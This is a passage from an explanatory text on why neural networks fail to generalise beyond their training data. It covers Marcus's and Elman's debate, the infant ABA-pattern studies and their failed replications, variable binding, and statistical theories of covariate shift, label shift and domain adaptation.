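Marcus partly relied on simulations, but there is now a short proof of a closely related limit. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, consider a learner that sees pairs of letters, with matching pairs such as AA marked good and others such as AG marked bad. No pair contains Y or Z. People readily judge that YY is good and YZ is bad. Let $L(D, w)$ be the rating the learner gives to the pair $w$ after training on the data $D$, and let $\tau$ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in second position. Swapping them leaves the data unchanged, because neither letter is in it. If the learner also has no built-in reason to treat the two letters differently, then swapping them in both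 the data and the test can't change its rating. Therefore

$$L(D, \mathrm{YZ}) = L(\tau(D), \tau(\mathrm{YY})) = L(D, \mathrm{YY})$$

The learner must rate the good pair and the bad pair the same. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that this result applies to networks of any depth that learn by backpropagation and have a separate input unit for each letter. Because the starting weights are random, the two ratings can differ in a single run, but neither pair is rated higher on average. The output is a yes-or-no judgement, so the difficulty extends beyond the one-to-one mappings Marcus used to make his case.

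Current language models have a related weakness. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that the embeddings of tokens absent from a transformer's training data collapse to nearly the same point, which makes it hard for the model to tell apart variables named with those tokens. The embeddings of 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused in its Gemma 3 models have collapsed in the same way.

### Why *blicket* is easy as a verb

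The recurrent network could handle some new words. Marcus trained one on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan", then tested it with a new verb, "John blickets ...". It predicted *Mary* and *Susan* with an activity of about 0.70 each, much higher than for any other word. A person would probably make the same prediction.

The network succeeded because the right answers were words it had already learned to predict. "John blickets" resembles phrases such as "John loves", which the network had learned to follow with *Mary* or *Susan*. Putting a new input into a familiar category is enough when the category determines the answer, but it doesn't help with a universal one-to-one mapping such as copying, because no familiar category contains the new output. To complete "A blicket is a ...", the network must produce *blicket*, a word it was never trained to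 produce.

Marcus argued that even the success was partly an accident. In a second stage of training, the network saw "John blickets Susan" repeatedly but never "John blickets Mary". Its prediction of *Susan* rose and its prediction of *Mary* fell. In the equation above, with both outputs at 0.70, the error signal is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.063$ for *Susan*, whose target is 1, and $-0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = -0.147$ for *Mary*, whose target is 0. Each example of *Susan* therefore also trains the network against predicting *Mary*. A person who learned that John blickets Susan would be no less willing than before to accept that he might blicket Mary.

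This last comparison is less convincing than the copying results. The network's task was to predict the next word, and *Mary* really had become an unlikely next word. Marcus treats a low prediction as a judgement that the sentence is ungrammatical, but people easily distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. Few people would expect to hear "John blickets the trombone", but its grammar is fine. The simulation shows that the network has only one number for both likelihood and grammaticality, which makes it hard to tell what the network has learned about grammar.

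### Elman's reply

Elman replied the same year, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that "outside the training space" could mean two different things. One was using a familiar word in an unfamiliar position, which Elman thought important. The other was responding to a feature the network had never perceived. Marcus's simulations tested the second, and Elman did not think that failing at it counted against a network.

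Animals fail in the second way too. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Adult speakers of Japanese have difficulty telling English *r* from *l*. People can't see infrared light, although pit vipers can detect it. Elman saw no reason to expect more from a network whose input unit had been inactive throughout training. Elman also thought the comparison between networks and people was unfair, because a word that is new to someone in an experiment is made of familiar sounds, while a network's only experience is usually the experiment.

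Elman described the weight from an unused input as shrinking towards zero. With the update rule above, the weight stays at its initial value and would shrink only if the modeller added a penalty on large weights. Either way, the network learns nothing useful from that input.

In a new simulation of the more important kind of generalisation, Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict words in a small artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. Some nouns were so rare that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to be likely to include every possibility. Elman picked a sample of 1,000 sentences in which *boy* sometimes appeared as a subject but never as an object, and looked at which words the network predicted after "girl talks to ...".

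After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network predicted other human nouns much more strongly than *boy*, in line with the sentences it had seen. After 10,000 steps it predicted *boy* as well. *Boy* had appeared in many of the same places as *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*. For instance, all of them could eat and give things, but only animals could chase or terrify in this language. The network had come to represent these words similarly, and it extended to *boy* what it had learned about the others. This was part of what Hadley had called strong systematicity.

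Elman also trained 22 networks for the same length of time on samples of between 20 and 5,000 sentences. Networks with larger samples saw each sentence less often but learned the grammar better. They did better even on six words that occurred equally often in every sample, so what they learned about other words must have helped with these six. Training on one word can affect how a network treats another through the hidden units they share, even if the output units learn separately.

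With more training, the network stopped predicting *boy* as an object. Elman regarded this as sensible, because if a common word never appears in one position, its absence starts to look like a fact about the language. English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice", and they have to learn that somehow. In Marcus's simulation, predictions of *Mary* had faded in the same way, and Marcus had counted that as a failure. Both networks first extended a pattern to an unseen case, then stopped doing so as the case continued not to occur. Whether that is good learning depends on whether the gap in the data is an accident, and the network's only evidence of that is how long the gap lasts.

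In the chapter on variables in *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus replied that Elman had changed the subject. The unit for *boy* had been active in training, so the word lay inside the training space, and predicting a set of plausible objects is not a one-to-one mapping. The reply is correct, but in making it Marcus conceded that a network without built-in variables can, at least for a while, use a known word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. Many of the examples that had made networks look hopeless were of that kind. Elman did not produce a network that could complete "a blicket is a ...". The comparison with infrared vision doesn't explain the control experiments either, since the network that could not copy 1111 had received a final 1 as input many times while learning to invert.

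A stronger objection is that the tests put networks at a disadvantage. A person shown binary strings knows that a 1 in the last place is the same symbol as a 1 in the third, and that the last place in the input corresponds to the last place in the output. A standard network receives the ten digits as ten unrelated signals. Mitchell and Bowers suggest imagining the task with different arbitrary symbols at every position and the order of the output scrambled. People would then find an unseen symbol much harder to deal with, because their problem would be closer to the network's. On this view, Marcus showed that people bring a useful assumption to the task that networks lack, but not where people got it.

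### How new is a new word?

Both sides accepted that much depends on whether each word has its own unit. If the modeller instead represents a word by a pattern across many units, such as its sounds or letters, a new word may use only units the network has already been trained on. Elman called one-unit-per-word codes useful but unrealistic. They make the outputs easy to read as probabilities, and by design they give the network no clues from the form of words.

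Later experiments by Brugiapaglia and colleagues give this some support. With one unit per letter, their networks showed no sign of rating YY above YZ. When each letter was represented by a different combination of three active units out of 26, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though imperfectly.

Marcus had two objections to relying on such codes. A new item can still contain a feature that training never covered, and overlapping patterns are hard to combine when several answers are right at once. Suppose that Hinton's network represented Arthur by units 1 and 2, Victoria by 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. Penny's children are Arthur and Victoria, so to name them the network should switch on all four units, but that pattern would also represent Penny and Mike. Elman had tried random overlapping codes in an early, unpublished version of the word predictor, and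 reported that its predictions were still poor at the end of training. Its hidden units nevertheless grouped similar words together, so the network had learned something about word classes that its outputs couldn't represent clearly.

A modeller may get a network to generalise by finding exactly the right features to encode each task. Marcus points out that the features then explain the success, and someone still has to explain where they come from.

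After hearing "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog", people can continue "Blicket biffle biffle ..." within seconds. Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, pointed out that *blicket* contains no sound or letter that an English speaker hasn't met. People may therefore not be leaving their training space when they complete the sentence, unless they represent each word by a single unit, which Marcus had not shown. Hadley still thought the example was a serious challenge to a single uniform network. He argued that connections between neurons can't change usefully in so short a time, so people must be combining skills they already have. If so, the question is whether a network could do the same with skills it had acquired for other purposes, which Marcus's simulations weren't set up to test.

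### What the argument covers

Marcus's argument is about what networks learn, not what they can represent. A person can build a network that copies ten digits perfectly by setting the weight from each input to the matching output to 1 and all the others to 0. Its wiring would be essentially the same as that of a copy circuit in a computer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 result, by contrast, was about representation: networks without hidden units can't represent certain functions at all. Marcus was also unmoved by proofs that some network can approximate almost any function, because they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a limited set of examples will find them.

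The argument also does not apply to every encoding. If a single unit represents a whole number by its level of activity, one connection can copy any number with a weight of 1, or double it with a weight of 2. A few examples are enough to set the weight. Marcus considers the unit effectively a variable, with its activity as the value. But such a network can learn little else, and could not, for example, learn to match names to telephone numbers.

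A trivial change in how digits are encoded can sometimes fix the failure. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) trained a one-layer network on the even-number task, representing the digit 0 by an activity of 1 and the digit 1 by an activity of 0. The last input was now always active in training, so its weight could change, and the network copied odd numbers almost perfectly. They called this a cheap hack, since it would stop working if more than one digit stayed fixed. But it confirms that the inactive input, and nothing deeper about odd numbers, caused the original failure in that network. They also argue that the underlying problem is common throughout machine learning. Training data usually vary in only some of the directions in which later data will vary, and smoothing the fit between examples doesn't help with the remaining directions.

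The most important condition is that the network learns each weight separately. Marcus allowed that a different learning procedure might avoid the problem, but suspected that it would turn out to implement operations over variables. Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position, so whatever they learn about one position applies to the rest. When Mitchell and Bowers gave the even-number task to a convolutional network, it copied every odd number correctly. Such a network treats each digit the same way whether or not the training examples included a 1 in that position, which comes close to Marcus's description of a copy instruction. Yet the design dates from 1980, almost two decades before Marcus set the problem, and was meant to recognise the same shape in different parts of a picture.

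## 1999 to 2001: infants who learn ABA patterns, and the case for built-in variables

Most of the evidence about people that Marcus presented in 1998 came from adults, who have had decades to practise noticing repetition. In 1999 Marcus, Vijayan, Bandi Rao and Vishton looked for the same ability in seven-month-olds. If infants could recognise a pattern in syllables they hadn't heard earlier in the experiment, long practice would be a less likely explanation.

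### The infant experiments

Each infant sat on a parent's lap and heard about two minutes of synthesised speech, made up of 16 different three-syllable "sentences" that each occurred three times. Half the infants heard only sentences of the form ABA, such as *ga ti ga* or *li na li*, and the other half heard only sentences of the form ABB, such as *ga ti ti*.

The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Half followed the familiar pattern and half did not. A light flashed in front of the loudspeaker while a sentence repeated, and the trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds or when 15 seconds had passed. The experimenters measured attention by how long each infant looked at the light.

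| Patterns compared | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with sound features controlled | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB, with sound features controlled | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment corrected a flaw in the first. Some of the ABA training sentences had a voiced consonant (one made with the vocal cords vibrating, like *g*), then an unvoiced one (like *t*), then another voiced one. The test sentence *wo fe wo* has the same sequence and *wo fe fe* does not, so infants might have recognised the voicing and ignored the syllables. In the second experiment, all the training consonants were voiced, while test sentences such as *ba po ba* mixed the two kinds. Infants might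 also have noticed only whether a syllable occurred twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain such a repetition, and infants still told them apart.

A network with one unit per syllable can't do this, because it learns nothing in training about the units for *wo* and *fe*. Marcus gave the task to Elman's word predictor, which failed to predict the last syllable of the new sentences. *Relations between Variables* reports that representing syllables by their sound features didn't help with the controlled syllables either, since the training sentences gave no information about how voiced and unvoiced consonants go together.

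Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn in at least two ways. They track which sounds tend to follow which, and they learn relations between placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". The researchers said that a neural network with the right design could learn such relations too.

### Similarity, experience and hidden variables

James McClelland, who had helped build the past-tense network, and David Plaut were not persuaded. They agreed that a network can extend what it has learned to a new syllable only if that syllable activates some of the same units as the old ones. But they argued that the shared units could be internal ones, shaped by seven months of hearing speech or by the way infants' hearing works from birth.

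For example, the syllables might have differed in loudness, which the experimenters had not checked. If infants hear loudness relative to neighbouring sounds, then "very loud, loud, loud" and "medium, soft, soft" both become "louder, softer, softer", and a pattern learned from one carries over to the other. Or infants might directly hear whether each syllable matches the one before. They would then hear an AAB sentence as "same, different" and an ABB sentence as "different, same", and an ordinary statistical learner can tell these apart without knowing anything about *wo*.

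Marcus accepted the point about shared units but thought it counted against such networks, because people often have to deal with new items that share nothing relevant with old ones. The suggestion about sameness also supports much of Marcus's argument, because a detector that can tell whether any two syllables match, including unfamiliar ones, performs an operation over variables. Infants could either learn to make this comparison or be born able to.

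The same question came up with the network models that followed. *Relations between Variables* counts at least nine in less than a year. Mark Seidenberg and Elman first trained a recurrent network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable matched the previous one. The network then learned to tell ABA from ABB sentences, and could do so with new syllables. Marcus objected that the program supplying the right answers was itself applying a rule, answering 1 if X equals Y and 0 otherwise. Seidenberg and Elman replied that a teacher's use of a rule does not put the rule inside the network. That seems right, but the infants had no teacher and heard only one of the two patterns before the test.

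Thomas Shultz's network had one input unit for each position in the sentence and represented each syllable as a number, such as 1 for *ga* and 3 for *li*. Marcus objected that each of these units was already a variable, so a single connection could copy any syllable. Vilcu and Hadley later found that the trained network did not copy syllables this way, and that it failed on syllables whose numbers lay outside the training range. So Marcus was probably wrong about how the network worked, but the network hadn't learned the general pattern either.

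Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes built a network that poses a more serious challenge because it has no obvious variable. It kept learning during the test, while a separate mechanism froze some of its internal connections. The network could then learn to treat *wo* and *fe* like syllables it already knew, and it learned new sentences faster if they followed the old pattern. Marcus and Bandi Rao tested whether it had learned ABA. After ABA training and some practice with *wo fe wo*, the network did better on *fe wo wo* than on *fe wo fe*, apparently because it had learned that *wo* comes last. Infants, by contrast, looked longer at *fe wo wo*, as they should if they expected ABA and the sentence surprised them.

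Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus made the most direct comparison by testing two versions of their network. The basic version failed. The other version stored the last five syllables and checked whether the current one matched any of them, and it succeeded. This supports Marcus's view that some part of the system has to compare syllables. But Dominey and Ramus added this check by hand, so their result does not rule out that training could produce one.

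Even a learner that has variables must choose between rules, because every ABA sentence also fits the rule "any three syllables". Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum later modelled this choice by assuming that each sentence is a random pick from all those a rule allows. If rule $r$ allows $|r|$ sentences, the probability of hearing a particular one is

$$p(t \mid r) = \frac{1}{|r|}$$

With eight syllables, the rule "any three syllables" allows 512 sentences, while the ABA rule allows 64 if A and B may be the same. Each ABA sentence is therefore eight times as probable under the ABA rule as under the broader one. After 16 sentences, the evidence favours ABA by a factor of $8^{16}$, or about 280 trillion. The calculation explains why a learner would prefer the narrower rule, but not how the learner came to consider it, because Frank and Tenenbaum supplied the list of candidate rules.

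### Later attempts to repeat the result

The modellers were all trying to explain a result from three groups of 16 infants. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on patterns of this kind, with 1,318 infants in all, and found a fairly small average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. They also checked whether journals might have published only positive results that arose by chance. If so, results that barely reached statistical significance should be about as common as very strong ones. Very strong ones were much more common, so Rabagliati and colleagues concluded that the effect was real.

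Infants learned patterns more easily from speech than from most other material. Rabagliati and colleagues thought this was because speech is meaningful to infants, who also did well with pictures of dogs, and with musical tones after watching people use tones to communicate. Infants also learned ABB patterns more easily than AAB patterns. An operation over variables should work the same way whatever their values, so the effect of the material is hard to explain on Marcus's account. A defender could reply that infants have the operation but only apply it to things they pay attention to.

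Larger studies have since failed to find the effect. Four laboratories repeated the ABA and ABB experiment with 96 seven-month-olds, using the original syllables and procedure, and found no difference in looking times. Leiden University (2022) reported that the linguist Claartje Levelt and her team were planning a much bigger international study, with new syllables because the original ones were mostly specific to English.

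*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of that study, in which thirty laboratories tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old. The infants did not look longer at the unfamiliar pattern than at the familiar one, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence of no effect. Age, experimental method and growing up with more than one language made no significant difference. Of the 31 groups of infants, 30 showed no evidence of learning. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of the infants twice, six months apart, and found no evidence of learning at either age.

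The study by Visser and colleagues deserves more weight than the earlier average because it was large and was a registered report, a format meant to prevent selective publication. The four-laboratory study used the old syllables and also failed, so the new syllables being harder to learn from would not explain both failures. Infants may still have noticed the pattern without looking longer when it changed, but the 1999 experiment is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds use variables. Marcus's argument about what people can do still holds, because adults can complete "a blicket is a ...", but the evidence that people can do this before they have had much time to learn how is now much weaker.

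### *The Algebraic Mind*

Marcus published *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, years before these doubts arose. The book makes three claims about the mind, any of which could be true without the others. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) describes them as follows.

The first is that the mind has operations over variables, such as adding *-ed* to any verb stem. The second is that it has structured representations, which keep track of how parts fit together. "The book that is on the table" and "the table that is on the book" have the same parts, but anyone who understands them can tell which thing is on which. The third is that the mind represents individuals separately from kinds, so that a person can think about Felix as well as about cats. Without this, it would be hard to understand that a toy that disappears behind a screen and comes out again is the same toy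 and not another one like it. Marcus argued that standard multilayer networks provide none of the three.

The first claim depends heavily on whether a network uses one node (unit) or many for each variable. McClelland's balance-beam model spread each variable, such as the number of weights on the left, over several nodes. A 1994 model by Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt used a single node for the same variable, whose activity was 3 when there were three weights.

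A single linear connection between two such nodes can only compute functions of the form $f(x) = mx + b$, so whichever function it learns applies to every number. A network with many nodes per variable can also learn arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, but standard training does not favour general rules, as Marcus had argued in 1998. He therefore thought that connectionists who used one node per variable had built in variables without saying so, and that those who used many had made general rules hard to learn.

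Elman's word predictor has one node for each word, but its input nodes together represent a single variable, the current word, so it counts as a network with many nodes per variable.

### How a brain might store a variable

If the mind uses variables, the brain must have some way of binding them to values. The simplest would be a separate node for every pairing, such as one for "John is the lover" and another for "Mary is the lover". Some neurons in monkeys do respond most strongly to a particular object in a particular place. But this scheme needs 512 nodes for 4 variables and 128 possible values, and it has no nodes for a newly met person. Smolensky's tensor products need only 23 nodes for the same variables and values, if two nodes encode the variable, seven encode the value and 14 hold their product. They can also represent a new person without new nodes. Marcus objected to the number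 of nodes they would need for nested sentences, which could reach about ten million at five levels of nesting.

Other researchers proposed that the brain uses timing to link things to their roles. To represent "Sam sold a book", the neurons for *Sam* and *seller* would fire together, and the neurons for *book* and *thing sold* would fire together at a different moment. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak built a model that used this method to generalise the copying task that Marcus's networks had failed to generalise. However, the brain can probably keep fewer than ten such pairings separate at once. That might be enough for short-term reasoning, but people remember perhaps millions of facts about who did what to whom.

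Marcus preferred registers, which hold a value until something replaces it. Someone who usually parks in lot L can remember, after a single occurrence, that they parked in lot E this morning. A single node that feeds its activity back into itself can work as a simple register. With suitable weights, an input of 1 switches it on, 0 switches it off, and 0.5 leaves it as it was. Marcus suggested that the brain might build registers from circuits like this, or store values inside individual cells, perhaps through changes in gene activity. He proposed "treelets", sets of registers arranged in a hierarchy, to represent structured thoughts.

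Marcus thought that genes guiding the brain's development, rather than learning, would construct the circuits, so the variables would be in a strong sense built in. He admitted that the proposal was speculative. It also left open which basic operations the brain applies to its registers, and how a learner works out from examples which operations to combine.

Chuma and colleagues propose a binding operation that could fill part of the gap. Their method shifts the digits of the value and compares them with the digits of the variable, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the variable is 1010, the value is 0111, and the shift moves the first digit to the end. The shifted value is 1110, and comparing it with 1010 gives 0100. Comparing 0100 with 1010 gives 1110 again, and reversing the shift recovers the original value, 0111. This works for any value, including one the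 system has never stored, and needs no training.

Chuma and colleagues designed the method for computer hardware, where recovery is exact. They see a similar arrangement in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, but they report no experiments on people or animals and expect recovery in a noisy brain to be approximate. Even a system that stored *wo* and *fe* perfectly might not know that *wo* should come next, because exact binding does not tell a learner which rule to apply.

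## 2000 to 2016: statisticians give distribution shift a theory

While cognitive scientists argued about new words and odd numbers, statisticians were working on a more everyday version of the problem. The people who answer a survey differ from the population it is about, and the inputs an experimenter chooses to test differ from those that turn up later. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) asked how to fit a model to one group in order to make predictions about another. His analysis relied on how the two distributions were related and assumed nothing about what goes on inside the model.

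### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict whether a patient has flu from one input, whether the patient has a fever. In the training data, 20% of patients have flu. Of the patients with flu, 60% have a fever, compared with 10% of those without flu. Out of 1,000 patients, 120 have a fever with flu and 80 have a fever without it, so a feverish patient has a 60% chance of having flu. Of the 800 patients without a fever, 80 have flu, or 10%.

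In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This would happen if the clinic began turning away five out of six people who had no fever. Feverish patients would then make up 60% of the total, but each would be as likely to have flu as before.

In label shift, the mix of answers changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, 60% of a clinic's patients might have flu, but flu would still cause fever as often as before.

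In concept shift, the relation between input and answer itself changes. For example, a new strain of flu might cause a fever in only 10% of the people who catch it, so a fever would no longer help to diagnose flu.

| | Patients with a fever | Chance of flu, with a fever | Chance of flu, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Covariate shift (clinic turns people away) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
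| Label shift (epidemic) | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Concept shift (new strain) | 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey recommends using cause and effect to identify which kind of shift has occurred. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, so a smoking ban changes the inputs to a model that predicts cancer from smoking habits, but not the risk for a given habit. Storkey also describes shifts that are harder to classify. Someone cleaning a handwriting dataset may discard illegible characters, and some characters are illegible more often than others.

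A known label shift is easy to correct, because the clinic can redo the calculation with the new share of flu patients. It may be able to estimate that share without new diagnoses. If 40% of patients have a fever and a share $q$ have flu, then $0.6q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.4$, which gives $q = 60\%$. But with this method, the clinic that turned people away would see fevers in 60% of its patients and conclude that all of them had flu, when only 40% did. The clinic can't tell from fever counts which kind of shift has happened, so it has to find out some other way.

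### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's method is for covariate shift. Let $\ell(x)$ be a model's average loss (its penalty for errors) on input $x$, and let $p_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{te}}$ be the training and test distributions of inputs. Because $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, $\ell(x)$ is the same in both settings. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$ then gives

$$\sum_x p_{\mathrm{te}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{te}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

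The left side is the loss on test cases, which requires test labels to measure. The right side is an average over training cases, with each loss multiplied by the ratio of test density to training density. Estimating this ratio requires test inputs but not their labels.

The rule "flu if there is a fever" is wrong for 40% of feverish patients and 10% of the others. Its training error is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 16\%$. After the clinic starts turning people away, feverish patients get a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and the others get $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The weighted training error is $0.2 \times 3 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 28\%$, which is the rule's true error on the new patients.

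Shimodaira showed that, with plenty of data, these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to express the true relation, and unweighted training is best when the model can express it. Storkey explains the difference with a straight line fitted to a curve. Weighting makes the line follow the part of the curve where the test inputs lie, but a model that could follow the whole curve wouldn't need weighting.

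Weighting can also let a handful of patients decide the result. If only one training patient in 1,000 had a fever, for example, each feverish patient would get a weight of 600. Such large weights make predictions unreliable, according to *Stratified Learning* (2021). One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, an idea that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also traces to Shimodaira. A power of one half would turn the clinic's weights of 3 and 0.5 into about 1.7 and 0.7. In simulations in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an unweighted estimate sometimes beat weighted ones even when the true ratio was known.

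The method would fail if no training patient had a fever, because the ratio would have zero in the denominator and there would be no feverish patient to weight. Marcus's copying network had the same problem, since reweighting even numbers can't produce an odd one. Weighting also can't supply a missing combination of familiar features, so it doesn't cover even the whole of what Marcus called the training space. When a model gets such inputs right, it does so because of its inductive bias.

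Some models do have enough of the right bias. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, proved that low-degree polynomials can carry over to a new distribution even when the density ratio has no upper limit. For binary inputs, their condition is that no single input has too much influence on the model's error. Marcus's network violates this condition because whether it copies a string correctly depends entirely on the last digit.

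A model that is allowed to decline some cases can tolerate some gaps in its training data, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates how large they can be. Suppose a model must answer at least 80% of cases with at most 10% of its answers wrong, and is perfect wherever it has training data. If 28% of new cases lie outside the training data, it can answer the other 72% correctly and guess on a further 8%. Even if all those guesses are wrong, exactly 10% of its answers are wrong. Beyond 28%, no method can guarantee the target, however many examples it has.

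### A bound on the error in a new domain

Importance weighting assumes that the right answers have not changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user, who may receive different messages and may disagree about what counts as spam. The labelled data come from a source domain, and the model will work in a target domain. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers the learner might choose, the target error $\varepsilon_T$ and the source error $\varepsilon_S$ satisfy

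$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The source error is what ordinary training reduces.

The middle term is half the divergence between the two input distributions, $D_S$ and $D_T$. It equals the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. One can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier can do no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero.

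The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and a learner with only source labels is unlikely to do well on the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $h$'s target error is at most $h^*$'s target error plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a source case only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

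Marcus's copying task shows how much the bound depends on the class $\mathcal{H}$. The source here is the even ten-digit strings, and the target is the odd ones. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains both "copy everything" and "copy the first nine digits, then write 0", the two rules agree on every source string but disagree on every target string. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound does not rule out an error on every target string.

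If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only rules that treat every position alike, it has four members: copy each digit, invert each digit, write all 0s or write all 1s. Any two of them disagree on nearly every string, and their rates of disagreement on odd and even strings differ by at most 1 in 512. Copying makes no errors in either domain, so the theory guarantees that a learner that copies the even strings perfectly will get at most 0.2% of the odd ones wrong. The convolutional network had roughly this advantage when it solved the task. In the theory's terms, a built-in operation over variables is one way to make the class of possible rules small.

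### Why neither condition can be dropped

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can do without a small divergence or a small $\lambda$, even under covariate shift. If either condition is dropped, then for any learner without target labels there is some task that meets the remaining conditions on which, at least half the time, it does no better than a coin toss.

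The even numbers illustrate the reasoning for divergence. $\lambda$ is zero and the learner receives the same data whether the odd numbers follow the copying rule or the rule that ends every answer in 0. The two rules give different answers for every odd number, so a learner that does well under one does badly under the other. Covariate shift also holds in both cases, but only because no number appears in both domains, so the assumption excludes neither rule.

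Closely spaced points on a line can illustrate the role of $\lambda$. The source contains every second point, all labelled 0, and the target contains the points in between. A classifier with a single cut-off can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. But the target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner cannot determine which from its data.

The same paper shows that importance weighting can do harm. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. The classifier must output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which makes the classifier output 0 throughout the target. Weighting fits it only to source cases above 0.9, so it outputs 1 there instead. If the target labels are 1, weighting cuts the error from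 100% to zero. If they have changed to 0, weighting raises it from zero to 100%, even though the learner receives the same data in both cases.

### Domain-adversarial training

The bound suggested a way to train neural networks. Since a network learns its own internal features, it might learn features that look alike for the source and target, which would shrink the divergence. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a method for this, and Ganin and colleagues developed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

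The network has three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The feature extractor turns a batch of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples into features.
2. The label predictor guesses the labels of the source examples. Backpropagation adjusts both the predictor and the extractor to reduce its errors.
3. The domain classifier guesses whether each example came from the source or the target, and backpropagation adjusts it to guess better.
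4. On the way back from the domain classifier to the extractor, the error signal passes through a "gradient reversal layer", which multiplies it by a negative number. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the domain classifier guess *worse*.

If training goes well, the features still predict the source labels but no longer indicate which domain an input came from. The label predictor is then applied to the target data.

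This procedure reduces the first two terms of the bound and ignores $\lambda$. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple case in which the procedure fails badly. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half have the label 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half have the label 1. A rule that assigns 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every input in both domains correctly, so $\lambda$ is zero.

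Now suppose the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any answer a classifier gives at any point is wrong in exactly one domain, so a classifier with no source error gets every target case wrong. The extractor has removed the divergence but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the training program cannot measure this increase without target labels.

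Label shift causes trouble even without such an extractor. Suppose 20% of patients in the source clinic have flu and 60% in the target clinic do. If the features have the same distribution in both clinics, a classifier that uses them must diagnose flu equally often in both, so its error rates in the two clinics must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this bound, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) called methods that match feature distributions "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

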